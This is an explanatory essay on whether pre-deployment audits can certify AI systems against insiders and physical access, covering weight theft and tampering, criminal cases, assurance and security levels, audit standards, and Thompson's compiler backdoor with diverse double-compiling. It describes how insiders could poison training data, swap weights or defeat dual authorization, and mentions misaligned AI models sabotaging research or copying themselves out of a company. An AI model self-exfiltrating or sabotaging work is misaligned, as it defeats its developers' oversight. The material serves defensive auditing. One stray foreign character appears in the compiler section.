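# Whether pre-deployment audits can certify AI systems against insiders and physical access

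## What a pre-deployment audit examines, and who the insiders are

A pre-deployment audit of an AI system is an independent examination of the system and the organisation that operates it, completed before release. The auditor examines the model, the software and machines around it, and the people who have access to them. The auditor may then sign a certificate stating that a defined claim held within a stated scope and period. Regulators and large customers may want a certificate that nobody with administrative rights or physical access to the machines can alter the system or steal its model weights (the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves). This is one of the hardest claims to support.

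That claim is about insiders, meaning people who misuse access they legitimately received, including contractors and data-centre staff as well as employees. A stranger who breaks in is not an insider, but the distinction is less clear once the stranger has an employee's login, because the intruder can then look much like staff in the records of the machines they reach. NDTV, carrying a Reuters investigation, reported one such case. The security firm Hacktron AI said three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July 2026 and gained access to some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its main code repository.

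### How an audit differs from a test

In a model evaluation, testers give the model questions and tasks and score what it does. They might measure how often it writes insecure code, or whether it refuses dangerous requests. The scores describe the copy the testers received and contain no information about who could later swap it for another.

Operators hire penetration testers to try to break into a target, under set rules and usually within a few weeks. The testers can prove that a way in exists by finding one, but if they fail, the operator learns only that this team did not find one in the time it had. Many of these tests also start from outside the network, whereas an insider already has access.

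An auditor starts with a claim and gathers evidence relevant to it. This can include settings, access lists, records of past changes, interviews, evaluation scores, penetration-test reports and the auditor's own tests. The auditor then judges whether the evidence as a whole supports the claim at the agreed level of assurance, and records that judgement in the certificate. Readers need to know the claim, the scope and the period to judge how far to rely on the certificate.

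### The parts of a deployed AI system

Several things besides the weights shape the answers a user gets. Companies divide control over them differently, but a typical division looks like this.

| Part | What it is | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The human-readable programs that train, test and run the model | Engineers with write access, and whoever approves and builds their changes |
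| Model weights | The learned numbers, stored as very large files | Researchers who train the model, and administrators of the storage |
| System prompt and settings | Standing instructions to the model, plus filters and limits | Product staff and engineers on call |
| Serving software | The programs that load the weights and return answers | Engineers who release it, and server administrators |
| Hardware | Servers, chips, drives and network equipment, with their built-in software | Technicians, suppliers, and anyone who controls the management plane |
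| People | The staff and contractors who hold all these rights | Managers who hire and assign them, and administrators who grant accounts |

The management plane is the set of separate controllers and networks that administrators use to run servers from below the operating system. Someone with access to it can restart a machine or replace its low-level software without logging in to its operating system.

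A one-line edit to the system prompt can change the answers every user receives without changing the weights, so an auditor who examined only the weights would miss it. Usually, many more people can read a part of the system than can change it. NDTV carried accounts from five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. Three people also said that employees often modified internal tools and that the changes were not always tested for security problems. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories under strict controls, that the shared repository does not contain the model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

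A deployment with invented figures can show the scale of the problem and what an auditor could and could not check. An operator runs one model on 20,000 servers at two sites. The model's weights are 500 billion numbers at two bytes each, or one terabyte. Forty administrators have privileged access, meaning they can change a system, its permissions or its records. Together they open 10,000 privileged sessions a year, or 250 each, which is roughly one every working day. Five custodians look after the cryptographic keys.

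### Theft and tampering

The claim about insiders covers both confidentiality and integrity, which need different evidence. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, apply these terms from information security to AI. Confidentiality means that the weights, the training data and the users' inputs and outputs stay secret. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the weights, the training data or the infrastructure that trains and runs the model. The third traditional goal is availability, which means that the system stays up. Banerjee and Aarne think that market incentives protect availability well, since outages cost money at once, and argue that integrity is the neglected goal. A threat model states which attackers, with which access and resources, a claim covers. The research organisation RAND has published a threat model and a defensive framework for keeping weights secret, but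 Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering.

A thief needs read access to the weights only once. A network link of ten gigabits a second can copy the hypothetical operator's terabyte of weights in under fifteen minutes. The copying leaves the original unchanged, and nobody can undo the theft. Someone who wants to tamper with the system needs write access to the weights, the training data, the code or the prompt. Tampering leaves an altered object that an auditor has some chance of finding, and the operator can restore a good copy if someone still knows which copy is good.

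A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. An auditor who records the hash of a model's weights today can recompute it in six months to check whether the file has changed. Copying a file does not change its hash, so this check cannot reveal whether someone has stolen a copy.

A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes to show that they approved a particular file. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. Banerjee and Aarne see signed checkpoints (saved versions of the model) as part of the most promising defence against a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one.

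A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a processor feature designed to isolate a program and its memory from the machine's administrator. On an ordinary server, an administrator can generally read anything in memory, including the weights of a running model.

Remote attestation is a hardware-signed report of what software a machine loaded. An auditor can use it to check remotely whether a server loaded the same software they examined, provided the signing hardware is trustworthy.

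### Four insiders

Banerjee and Aarne rate an insider attack on the integrity of an AI system as moderately likely. Severe legal penalties deter people, but an insider with a motive (recruitment by a foreign service, ideology, a personal grievance) already has legitimate access and knows where the monitoring has gaps. An insider's capabilities depend largely on their job.

The first insider is a researcher who can read the weights. Researchers need the weights for experiments, so a request to open the file looks like ordinary work, and read access is enough to steal them. Researchers who train models can often tamper with them too, by poisoning the training data instead of editing the finished weight file. Late in training, developers shape a model's behaviour with data that comes mostly from private sources, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that an outsider usually cannot reach it. An insider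 can, and can also study the company's data filters before writing examples that will get past them. The poisoned weights are then the official ones, with a valid hash and signature.

An administrator may have no interest in the model and no permission to open it, but can often grant that permission to any account, restart the serving software with different files, and perhaps delete the record of having done so. The motive may simply be money. In *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, the lawyer McConnell (2026) contrasts a spy who quietly copies trade secrets with an administrator willing to sell network access to a ransomware group. Controls that suit one may do little about the other. A company might catch the spy by analysing behaviour over a long period and keeping projects strictly apart, whereas misuse of privileges and sudden changes in conduct are more likely to expose the administrator.

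The technician at the rack often works for a data-centre landlord or a maintenance contractor and may have no account on the servers. Physical access partly makes up for this, because a technician can pull out a drive, attach a device to a port, or connect to the management plane. The operating system's logs may not record the visit.

Insiders may also act together. Many controls require a second person to approve or review what the first one does, and they fail if the two agree to cheat. The invented operator's 40 administrators make 780 possible pairs. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced an indictment alleging, but not proving, that three engineers conspired to steal trade secrets from Google and other firms. A group that includes a senior executive is worse because, as Banerjee and Aarne note,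 senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They may also hire the auditor.

Banerjee and Aarne put misaligned AI agents, meaning AI systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended, in a separate category. But when a company lets such an agent do engineering work, it gives the agent access, and much of what an auditor asks about a human engineer's access rights also applies to the agent's.

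### Two criminal cases

On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer. The documents described Google's AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The department's account does not mention model weights.

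In August the trial judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions for lack of evidence that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge sentenced him on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

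Ding's method matters more to an auditor than his sentence. He used authorised access, routine credentials and approved tools, as McConnell stresses, and such conduct can go on for months without setting off an alarm. Google eventually noticed anomalous activity and referred it to law enforcement. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* also reports prosecutors' allegation that an intern used Ding's Google badge several times while Ding was in China, to make him appear to be at the office. If so, the records correctly showed that his badge was used but wrongly indicated that he was there.

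The OpenAI case has not reached a verdict. OpenAI confirms that it found a recording device hidden in one of its offices, called in the FBI and dismissed an employee. The rest comes from prosecutors, who allege that an engineer plugged the recorder into the back of a television in a conference room he had no authority to enter, according to KSAT's summary of their complaint, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The room had no camera at the time. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, about two days after it was installed, and that a photograph in the complaint shows the engineer looking behind the television on 5 October. If the allegations are true, he used legitimate access to the building to get into a room that was off limits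 to him.

He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications. Prosecutors first said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage or stolen trade secrets. A week later, one of them told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A judge released him on a $1 million bond, and in late November prosecutors moved to return him to custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. OpenAI said in October, early in the investigation, that it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

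Both cases concern confidentiality, and neither shows anyone altering a model's weights. They are weak evidence about how often insiders tamper, because there are only two and because a person who plants hidden behaviour in a model has every reason to keep the model looking normal. The law on tampering is also less settled. Banerjee and Aarne expect that, where no foreign government is involved, prosecutors would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute. To their knowledge, no court has tested it against an employee who subverts a model through access the employer granted.

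### The problem of time

Insiders are there all year, but an auditor observes the system for only a few weeks. At the invented operator, a four-week audit would coincide with about 770 of the year's 10,000 privileged sessions, so even an auditor who watched all 770 would see less than 8 per cent of the year's total.

An insider may have acted before the audit begins. If a researcher poisoned the training data in the spring, an auditor who hashes the weights in the autumn will record the poisoned version without detecting the poisoning. Past theft is even harder to detect. Ding had finished uploading by the early summer of 2023 and did not download the files to his own computer until December. An auditor who inspected Google's documents in between would have found them all in place, and only records of past transfers could have pointed to him. New controls cannot record earlier acts either,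 so the camera that OpenAI added to its conference room could not film the installation.

Insiders generally know when an audit is under way. They may have helped choose the dates, and they may extract the records and select the servers for inspection. An administrator who intends harm can behave well for the month the audit lasts.

After the auditor leaves, the 40 administrators still have their access rights, and the engineers still have to change the code, the prompt and the serving software to keep the system working. Any of them can tamper with the system after release, even if the auditor saw no tampering during the audit.

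## Stating the claim and choosing the standard to audit against

An auditor cannot test whether a system is "secure against insiders" until someone specifies which insiders and what they must be unable to do. At the invented operator, insiders could include an administrator who can restart servers but cannot open the weights, or two researchers who have recruited a data-centre technician. A control that stops the administrator may be useless against the group, so two honest auditors who assume different insiders could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

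The operator and the auditor can avoid this by agreeing, before the work starts, on the asset, the attacker, the attacker's initial access, how many people may be working together, the period, and what they will take on trust.

### A vague claim and a testable one

Suppose the operator begins with this:

> Our AI system is secure against insiders and physical access.

Whatever attack the auditor pulls off, the operator can reply that it never meant the claim to cover that one. A testable version of one part of the claim might read:

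> Between 1 March and 31 May, no administrator acting alone, with the accounts and permissions they held at the time, could make any of our 20,000 servers run altered model weights without a second administrator approving the change or the security team receiving an alert within ten minutes. We assume the server hardware is genuine, nobody physically interfered with a server, and the security team is honest.

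The auditor can try to disprove this claim, for example by asking an administrator, working alone, to load a harmlessly altered copy of the weights onto a spare server with the same settings as the others. If the altered copy runs and ten minutes pass with no approval and no alert, the claim is false. If the attempt fails, the auditor has learned about only one route, so they would also read the permission settings and look for others. The attempt also tests the controls on only one day. To support a claim about March to May, the auditor needs evidence that the controls worked throughout those three months, which auditors call evidence of operating effectiveness.

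The asset in this claim is narrow because it excludes the system prompt and other copies of the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. Developers keep research models, preview versions and saved checkpoints, and sometimes transfer custom weights to a customer's data centre. The operator therefore needs to list the copies the claim covers.

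Theft needs a separate claim with different numbers. An alert within ten minutes may be tolerable for tampering because the operator can undo the changes, although users will have received answers from the altered model by then. In the same ten minutes, a thief with a ten-gigabit link could copy three-quarters of the model. To prevent theft, the operator would need to block the transfer or detect it within seconds.

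The claim also covers only administrators, so the operator needs separate claims for researchers who can read the weights and for technicians. For a technician, the operator might specify half an hour alone at an open rack, with no account on any server. An auditor can test that too, but with different tools and probably different staff.

The claim relies on dual authorization, a rule that two people must approve an action before it can happen. If each of the 40 administrators can approve any other's change, any of the 780 pairs could defeat the rule by colluding. If only the five key custodians can give the second approval, and none of them is an administrator, a dishonest administrator must recruit one of those five, and the number of possible pairs falls to 200. This makes collusion harder, but the operator still cannot claim to withstand two colluders.

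Assumptions need the closest reading, because an operator can make almost any claim true by assuming enough. If this operator assumed that all 40 administrators were honest, the claim would no longer include an attacker, and the auditor would have nothing to test. Assuming that nobody touched the hardware is reasonable in a claim about administrators, as long as the operator does not present the result as protection against technicians.

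### How much the auditor takes on trust

A precise claim can still rest on weak evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how confident an auditor is in an audit's conclusions. The levels do not measure how good the security is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
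|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and actual practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
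| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion among several parties; compromised hardware supply chains | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and systems with the safeguards removed | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

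Brundage and colleagues attach very high uncertainty to the costs, and their 2027 dates depend on significant investment starting soon.

At AAL-1, the auditor questions several versions of the model through its programming interface, switches some safety filters on and off, and reads a limited set of internal documents. The company supplies an organisation chart and written statements about how it trained the model, and the auditor largely accepts those statements without checking them. An auditor with this access could say a good deal about how the model responds to requests for help with a cyberattack, but almost nothing about whether an administrator could replace the model.

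An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. The auditor reads samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and the decisions that led to a release. The auditor also interviews staff from several departments, repeats some of the company's tests, and compares statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models to check that they match. Brundage and colleagues state that this approach assumes the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. The auditor therefore still depends heavily on the company's word that the samples are genuine.

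At AAL-3 the auditor has full access to the models, may examine any system or decision, and monitors the company for years, so the audit should uncover most concealment. Even so, Brundage and colleagues think that a very sceptical party, who expected the company to take any chance to cheat, would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high. The auditors still assume that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

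Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand deliberate deception by a determined and well-funded company. At this level, several independent teams inspect buildings at short notice, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They also rely on tamper-evident logs, which are built to reveal later deletion or alteration. Brundage and colleagues compare this with verifying an arms-control treaty.

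These levels mainly address a company that deceives its auditor. In an honest company with a dishonest administrator, managers may instead give the auditor false information that they believe is true. If the administrator who altered the weights also exports the log samples, an AAL-2 auditor is no better off than if the whole company were lying. An AAL-3 auditor would probably do better, but Brundage and colleagues concede that this level is vulnerable to compromised monitoring and collusion, and a few administrators who run the monitoring could exploit both weaknesses. A claim that covers several colluding insiders therefore seems to need something close to AAL-4.

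That is hard to fit in before a release. A four-week audit is long enough only for AAL-1. An AAL-3 auditor could still give an opinion before release, but only if they had started working inside the company long before the model was ready.

The date Brundage and colleagues gave for AAL-2 has passed. It depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' intellectual property during an audit. The work on standards was still incomplete in July 2026, at least for the buildings and machines. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found a lack of established standards, guidelines and best practices for securing AI data centres. This is only indirect evidence, since an auditor could do AAL-2 work with its own methods, but an operator offered an "AAL-2 audit" should ask to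 see them. The 2027 dates have not yet arrived. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 very difficult at the least and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### RAND's security levels

A certificate should give both a security level, which describes the attacker that the defences should stop, and an assurance level, which describes the auditor's confidence. An auditor might find with little confidence that a company can resist organised crime, or with great confidence that it can resist only amateurs.

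RAND (2024) defined five security levels for model weights after interviewing experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. A system at SL1 should stop amateurs, and a system at SL2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. SL3 adds protection against cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to protect against standard operations by leading state hacking groups, and SL5 against top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 and warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. An SL2 certificate, even if accurate, would therefore not support a claim that a system is secure against the operator's own staff.

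RAND takes physical attack and recruitment seriously. Its list of 38 ways to steal weights includes direct access to machines, armed break-ins, bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the company. One example is a $180 USB cable that a technician could plug in within seconds and that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. For SL3, RAND recommends companies keep data centres guarded or locked at all times, sweep them for unauthorised devices, test the physical security by trying to break in, and require several people to authorise sensitive access to the weights.

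An auditor who certifies SL3 should not imply that the certification covers every insider. RAND sorts attackers by the resources behind the operation, and its example at SL3 is a disgruntled employee. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service may have that service's tools and advice in addition to insider access, so by RAND's logic they plausibly belong at SL4 or SL5.

The 2024 levels also cover only theft, so RAND did not count poisoned training data among its attacks. An operator could therefore meet SL3 and have no defense against an administrator who swaps the weights. Some of the recommended measures, such as regularly comparing systems with a known good configuration, would help against tampering, but RAND did not choose or grade them for that purpose.

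RAND did not intend the levels for certification either, calling them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, disagreed about details of SL3, and were deeply divided over SL4 and SL5. Some insisted that a company must cut the number of people authorised to access the weights, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If all 40 of the invented operator's administrators could access the weights, the stricter experts would probably object before an auditor had tested anything.

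RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, gives auditors a list they can use more directly. It contains 262 controls, adapted from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. They address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible, and are again meant to protect against organised criminals and insiders. RAND expects that a company can put the controls in place in stages over six to twelve months.

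An auditor can check a list of controls more consistently than a broad aim such as stopping cybercriminals, but checking the list takes time. A single auditor with 20 working days would have to check 13 controls a day, and would spend much of that time reading policies and settings, with little left to try to defeat the controls. The operator also has to start early, because if it finishes installing a control the week before release, the auditor can judge the design but has almost no history to examine.

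The control set is about model weights, as the 2024 levels were. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has a separate set of levels for knowledge about how to build AI systems. Ding, for example, took documents about chips and supercomputer software, which even an accurate certificate would not have covered if it was limited to model weights.

### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to defend against much stronger attackers, whose operations are comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with state support and a budget of up to $1 billion. It covers insiders and physical intrusion. It also aims to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality, and research and software as well as the weights. Its scope therefore fits a claim about both theft and tampering better than RAND's does.

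The proposal divides staff into five tiers according to the sensitivity of their access. Companies would run baseline checks on people in the lowest tier, and would interview people in the top two tiers as well as their references. Only people in the top tier could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they would have to go in pairs. Critical operations on the protected models would need dual authorization. The proposal also has strict requirements for buildings and hardware.

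Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned AI models as a distinct form of insider threat, since a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the company. Many defences against spies would also help against such models, but this version has no measures specific to them.

The March 2026 text is a preliminary draft, version 0.1. It concentrates on work that companies must plan years ahead, and Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 will require many other controls. They also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. If it cannot, an auditor could confirm that a company followed every vetting rule and still have no good reason to think the vetting would catch a recruited spy. The group behind the draft wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. An auditor could use the draft now to assess a company's preparations, but could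 not honestly certify that the company had reached SL5.

### NIST, SOC 2 and Common Criteria

In their NIST draft, SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson analyse threats to AI data centres and make some basic recommendations. The critical risks they list include insiders, such as employees, contractors and administrators who steal, sabotage or accidentally expose models. They add that autonomous AI agents are becoming insiders too. But they limit the draft to the computing environment and leave the site perimeter, building, supply chain and personnel to related work, so it omits most of the physical and personnel controls against a dishonest technician.

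They also criticise traditional audits for relying on point-in-time snapshots. They argue that AI systems change so often that operators need automatic, real-time logs wherever anyone handles the data, and they recommend that a person give final approval to critical actions, such as moving a model into production. These are sensible starting points for an auditor, but the draft is not a finished list of requirements.

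The public could comment on it until 25 September 2026. It is voluntary for private companies, but Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from a US law firm, notes that earlier NIST publications have ended up in government contracts and that this one may too.

Many technology companies already have a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on a service company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, which include restrictions on logins and entry to buildings. In a Type I report, the accountants judge whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Type II is much more useful for a claim about insiders, but an operator preparing a new system for release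 may have only a few weeks of history.

Under SOC 2, a company describes its own system and selects controls to meet the criteria. No criterion defines the attacker that the system must withstand, such as two administrators working together. The accountants might confirm that managers reviewed the list of administrators every quarter. That is useful evidence, but any of the 40 administrators could pass the review and still misuse their access. A company may also leave its data-centre landlord's controls out of the report, provided it discloses this. Anyone concerned about a technician with physical access to the servers would then need a separate report from the landlord.

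Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security products such as firewalls and smart-card chips. The vendor usually writes a document called a security target, which states what the product protects, which threats it addresses and what the vendor assumes about the product's surroundings. A laboratory then evaluates the product against that document.

Vendors of network equipment commonly assume that administrators are trustworthy and that the owner keeps the equipment in a physically protected place. These assumptions are reasonable because vendors don't control the customer's staff or buildings, but they exclude the two attackers that matter here, insiders and people with physical access. If the invented operator bought a certified firewall, any of its 40 administrators might still be able to open a path through it for stolen weights without contradicting the certificate.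 The scheme can accommodate stronger claims. For example, laboratories physically attack smart-card chips because thieves can get hold of them. An auditor who receives a Common Criteria certificate therefore has to read its assumptions before counting it as evidence of protection against insiders.

### Why general standards leave gaps

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, surveys how widely used standards, including SOC 2 and several from NIST, apply to data centres that train frontier models for a single owner. The foundation concluded that the standards were not designed for AI training. It considered many of their controls fundamental, but some of their assumptions about ordinary data centres do not hold in an AI cluster.

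Several of the gaps the foundation identified would help an insider. Companies save checkpoints during training to recover from failures, but each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. A standard that treats these files as routine backups may leave a backup administrator with easy access to the weights. Another gap is in the management plane, where a compromise may affect an entire cluster. Conventional security tools often inspect traffic entering and leaving a data centre, but most traffic in a training cluster moves between machines inside it, at speeds that can make inspection impractical. The foundation also found that data-centre standards rarely call for enough protection against emanations, the stray signals from equipment that a nearby spy may be able to read.

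The remaining gaps are in the supply of specialised hardware, where buyers have little bargaining power, and in the response to an attack. A company that stops a training run to investigate an alarm loses expensive computing time, so its managers have a reason to keep the run going.

The foundation found that AI companies must either treat their facilities like traditional data centres or improvise their own controls, with no consistent basis for assessment. It recommended starting from an established set of controls, such as NIST's for high-impact systems, and adding the further controls that AI clusters need. RAND's SL3 controls and the SL5 draft both build on NIST's catalogue.

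The invented operator could similarly use RAND's SL3 controls for theft and write its own claims about tampering, with additional controls for the prompt, the training data and the management plane. A SOC 2 Type II report could provide evidence of how its ordinary access controls had worked. The foundation studied training centres, so the auditor would still have to check which of its findings apply to 20,000 servers that answer users' questions. This would be more work than adopting one standard, but none of the published standards covers the whole claim in a form that an auditor can certify today.

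### The insiders that developers leave out

Some AI companies also have their own security standards, and an auditor may be asked to certify that a company meets them. In that case, the company under audit defines who counts as an insider.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 Security Standard, which aims to prevent people from illicitly obtaining model weights. The amended footnote excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the standard, which had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". After the change, a skilled employee with a grievance and no foreign backer could fall outside the standard. Anthropic put the ASL-3 protections into effect that same month with the release of Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

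The exclusion is defensible, because stopping a capable insider is expensive and may slow research, and a company that publishes the limits of its protection is more honest than one that promises security against everyone. But an auditor who certified compliance with that version without mentioning the footnote would mislead most readers. The similar names make the omission more misleading, because RAND's SL3 includes insider threats and has no matching exclusion for sophisticated insiders.

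Before applying such a standard to the invented operator, the auditor would need to know what makes an insider "sophisticated". If the term includes anyone who can alter permissions and delete the evidence, the standard may not cover the administrators whom customers worry about most. The auditor would also need to know whether the staff of a cloud company that hosts the weights count as insiders, since they may have physical access without having worked for the developer. Anthropic has revised its policy since 2025, so a certificate that relies on it should give the version number and reproduce the exclusions in full.

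## Reviewing the code and tying it to the program that runs

Once the operator and the auditor have agreed on a claim, the auditor can begin with the source code. At the invented operator, the serving software matters most for a claim about tampering, because it checks the hash of the weights before loading them. If an insider hid an exception in that check, the servers would accept one particular altered file without raising an alarm. An auditor would want to read that code closely, but the servers run a program built from source code, not the source code itself.

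### From source code to running program

A compiler is a program that translates source code into an executable, a file of instructions for the processor. Typically, an engineer proposes a change to the source code and a colleague approves it. A build server then combines the approved code with any outside libraries and runs the compiler. The company signs the resulting package and installs it on its servers. An insider with the right access can interfere at any of these steps.

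| Link | What an insider could change | Check that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Add malicious code, openly or disguised as something harmless | Review by a second engineer, then by the auditor |
| Approval | Alter the code after a colleague has approved it | Comparing the hash of the approved version with that of the version sent to the build server |
| Compiler | Make it insert instructions that the source does not contain | Diverse double-compiling, explained below |
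| Build server | Swap a source file or library while the build is running | An independent rebuild |
| Signed package | Replace the package after the build | Checking the signature, if the insider cannot use the signing key |
| Running program | Replace the program on some of the servers | Measuring the software at start-up |

An auditor can read every line of the serving software's source code and find nothing wrong, but this does not show that the 20,000 servers run a program built from that code. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, observes that many security evaluations assume that the source accurately represents the executable.

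Auditors can compile the reviewed source again and compare the result with the program on the servers. If someone replaced the program after the build, the two files will differ. But this test relies on the compiler, and an insider may have altered that too.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how such an attack would work in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He began with a harmless example. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab character. To add this symbol to a C compiler, a programmer first writes in the compiler's source that `\v` means character number 11, then compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the number 11 in the source with `\v` itself, because the installed compiler already translates `\v` to 11. Every later compiler inherits the number, even though it no longer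 appears in the source.

Thompson used the same trick for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. He described a compiler with two hidden additions. One recognised the source of the Unix login program and made the compiled版 program accept an extra password that Thompson knew. The other recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both additions into the new compiler. An attacker would compile this version once, install it, and delete the additions from the source. Anyone who later recompiled the clean source with the installed compiler would get another corrupted compiler, so comparing the two would not reveal the additions.

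Someone able to replace the invented operator's compiler could attack the hash check in the same way. The replacement compiler would recognise the check and produce serving software that accepted one altered weights file. The auditor could read the source code of both the serving software and the compiler and find no trace of the attack.

Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself. Taken literally, that would rule out any audit, since no auditor writes their own compiler and operating system. His argument shows that the attack is possible, but not how common it is. The hidden code has to keep recognising its targets as programmers revise them, although Wheeler warns that an attacker can plant several triggers in case one stops working. Wheeler thinks that one knowledgeable person could write the attack and that getting access to the compiler would usually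 be harder, but some insiders already have that access.

### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

In a short online posting in 1998, the programmer Henry Spencer suggested a way to detect Thompson's attack. Wheeler developed it into a method called diverse double-compiling, proved that it works under stated assumptions, and tested it on real compilers.

Suppose the operator uses a compiler A, and *s* is supposed to be A's source code. The auditor obtains an unrelated compiler, T. Writing *c*(*s*, X) for the result of compiling *s* with compiler X, the auditor proceeds as follows:

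1. Compile *s* with T to produce a new compiler, B = *c*(*s*, T).
2. Compile *s* again, this time with B, to produce C = *c*(*s*, B).
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

T translates the source into different instructions from those in A, so B will differ from A. But B should behave as *s* specifies, and so should A if it has not been tampered with, so both should produce the same output from the same source. A compiler built from its own source should reproduce itself, so C should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's additions, C will lack them and the files will differ, unless T somehow inserts the same additions. If an older version of the compiler built A, the auditor uses the older version's source in step 1.

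The method assumes that T interprets the programming language as *s* requires and that the compiler is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. The auditor must also have good reason to believe that nothing in T, the machines, the comparison tool or the process for obtaining the files would corrupt the result. T may be slow or contain bugs, or even malicious code, as long as none of this affects the test. A match shows only that the source and the executable correspond, so a backdoor written openly into *s* will be in both A and C.

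Wheeler tried diverse double-compiling on four compilers, including a Lisp compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted. The corrupted compiler could reproduce itself from clean source, so it passed the ordinary recompilation test. Diverse double-compiling exposed it, and the differences between the files showed that it treated a login program specially.

His other tests show how much work the method can take. For a small C compiler called tcc, the files at first did not match. After much effort, Wheeler traced the mismatch to an innocent bug and to two unused bytes that the compiler had left unset. He also spent a long time trying to recreate Fedora's version of GCC, a widely used compiler, but failed because the Fedora project had not recorded enough about how it built the program. He then built his own copy of GCC and checked it with Intel's compiler. Even then, he had to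 use the same folder name in both builds, because GCC stored the name inside the finished program. An auditor with four weeks could easily spend them all on such problems unless the operator had kept complete build instructions.

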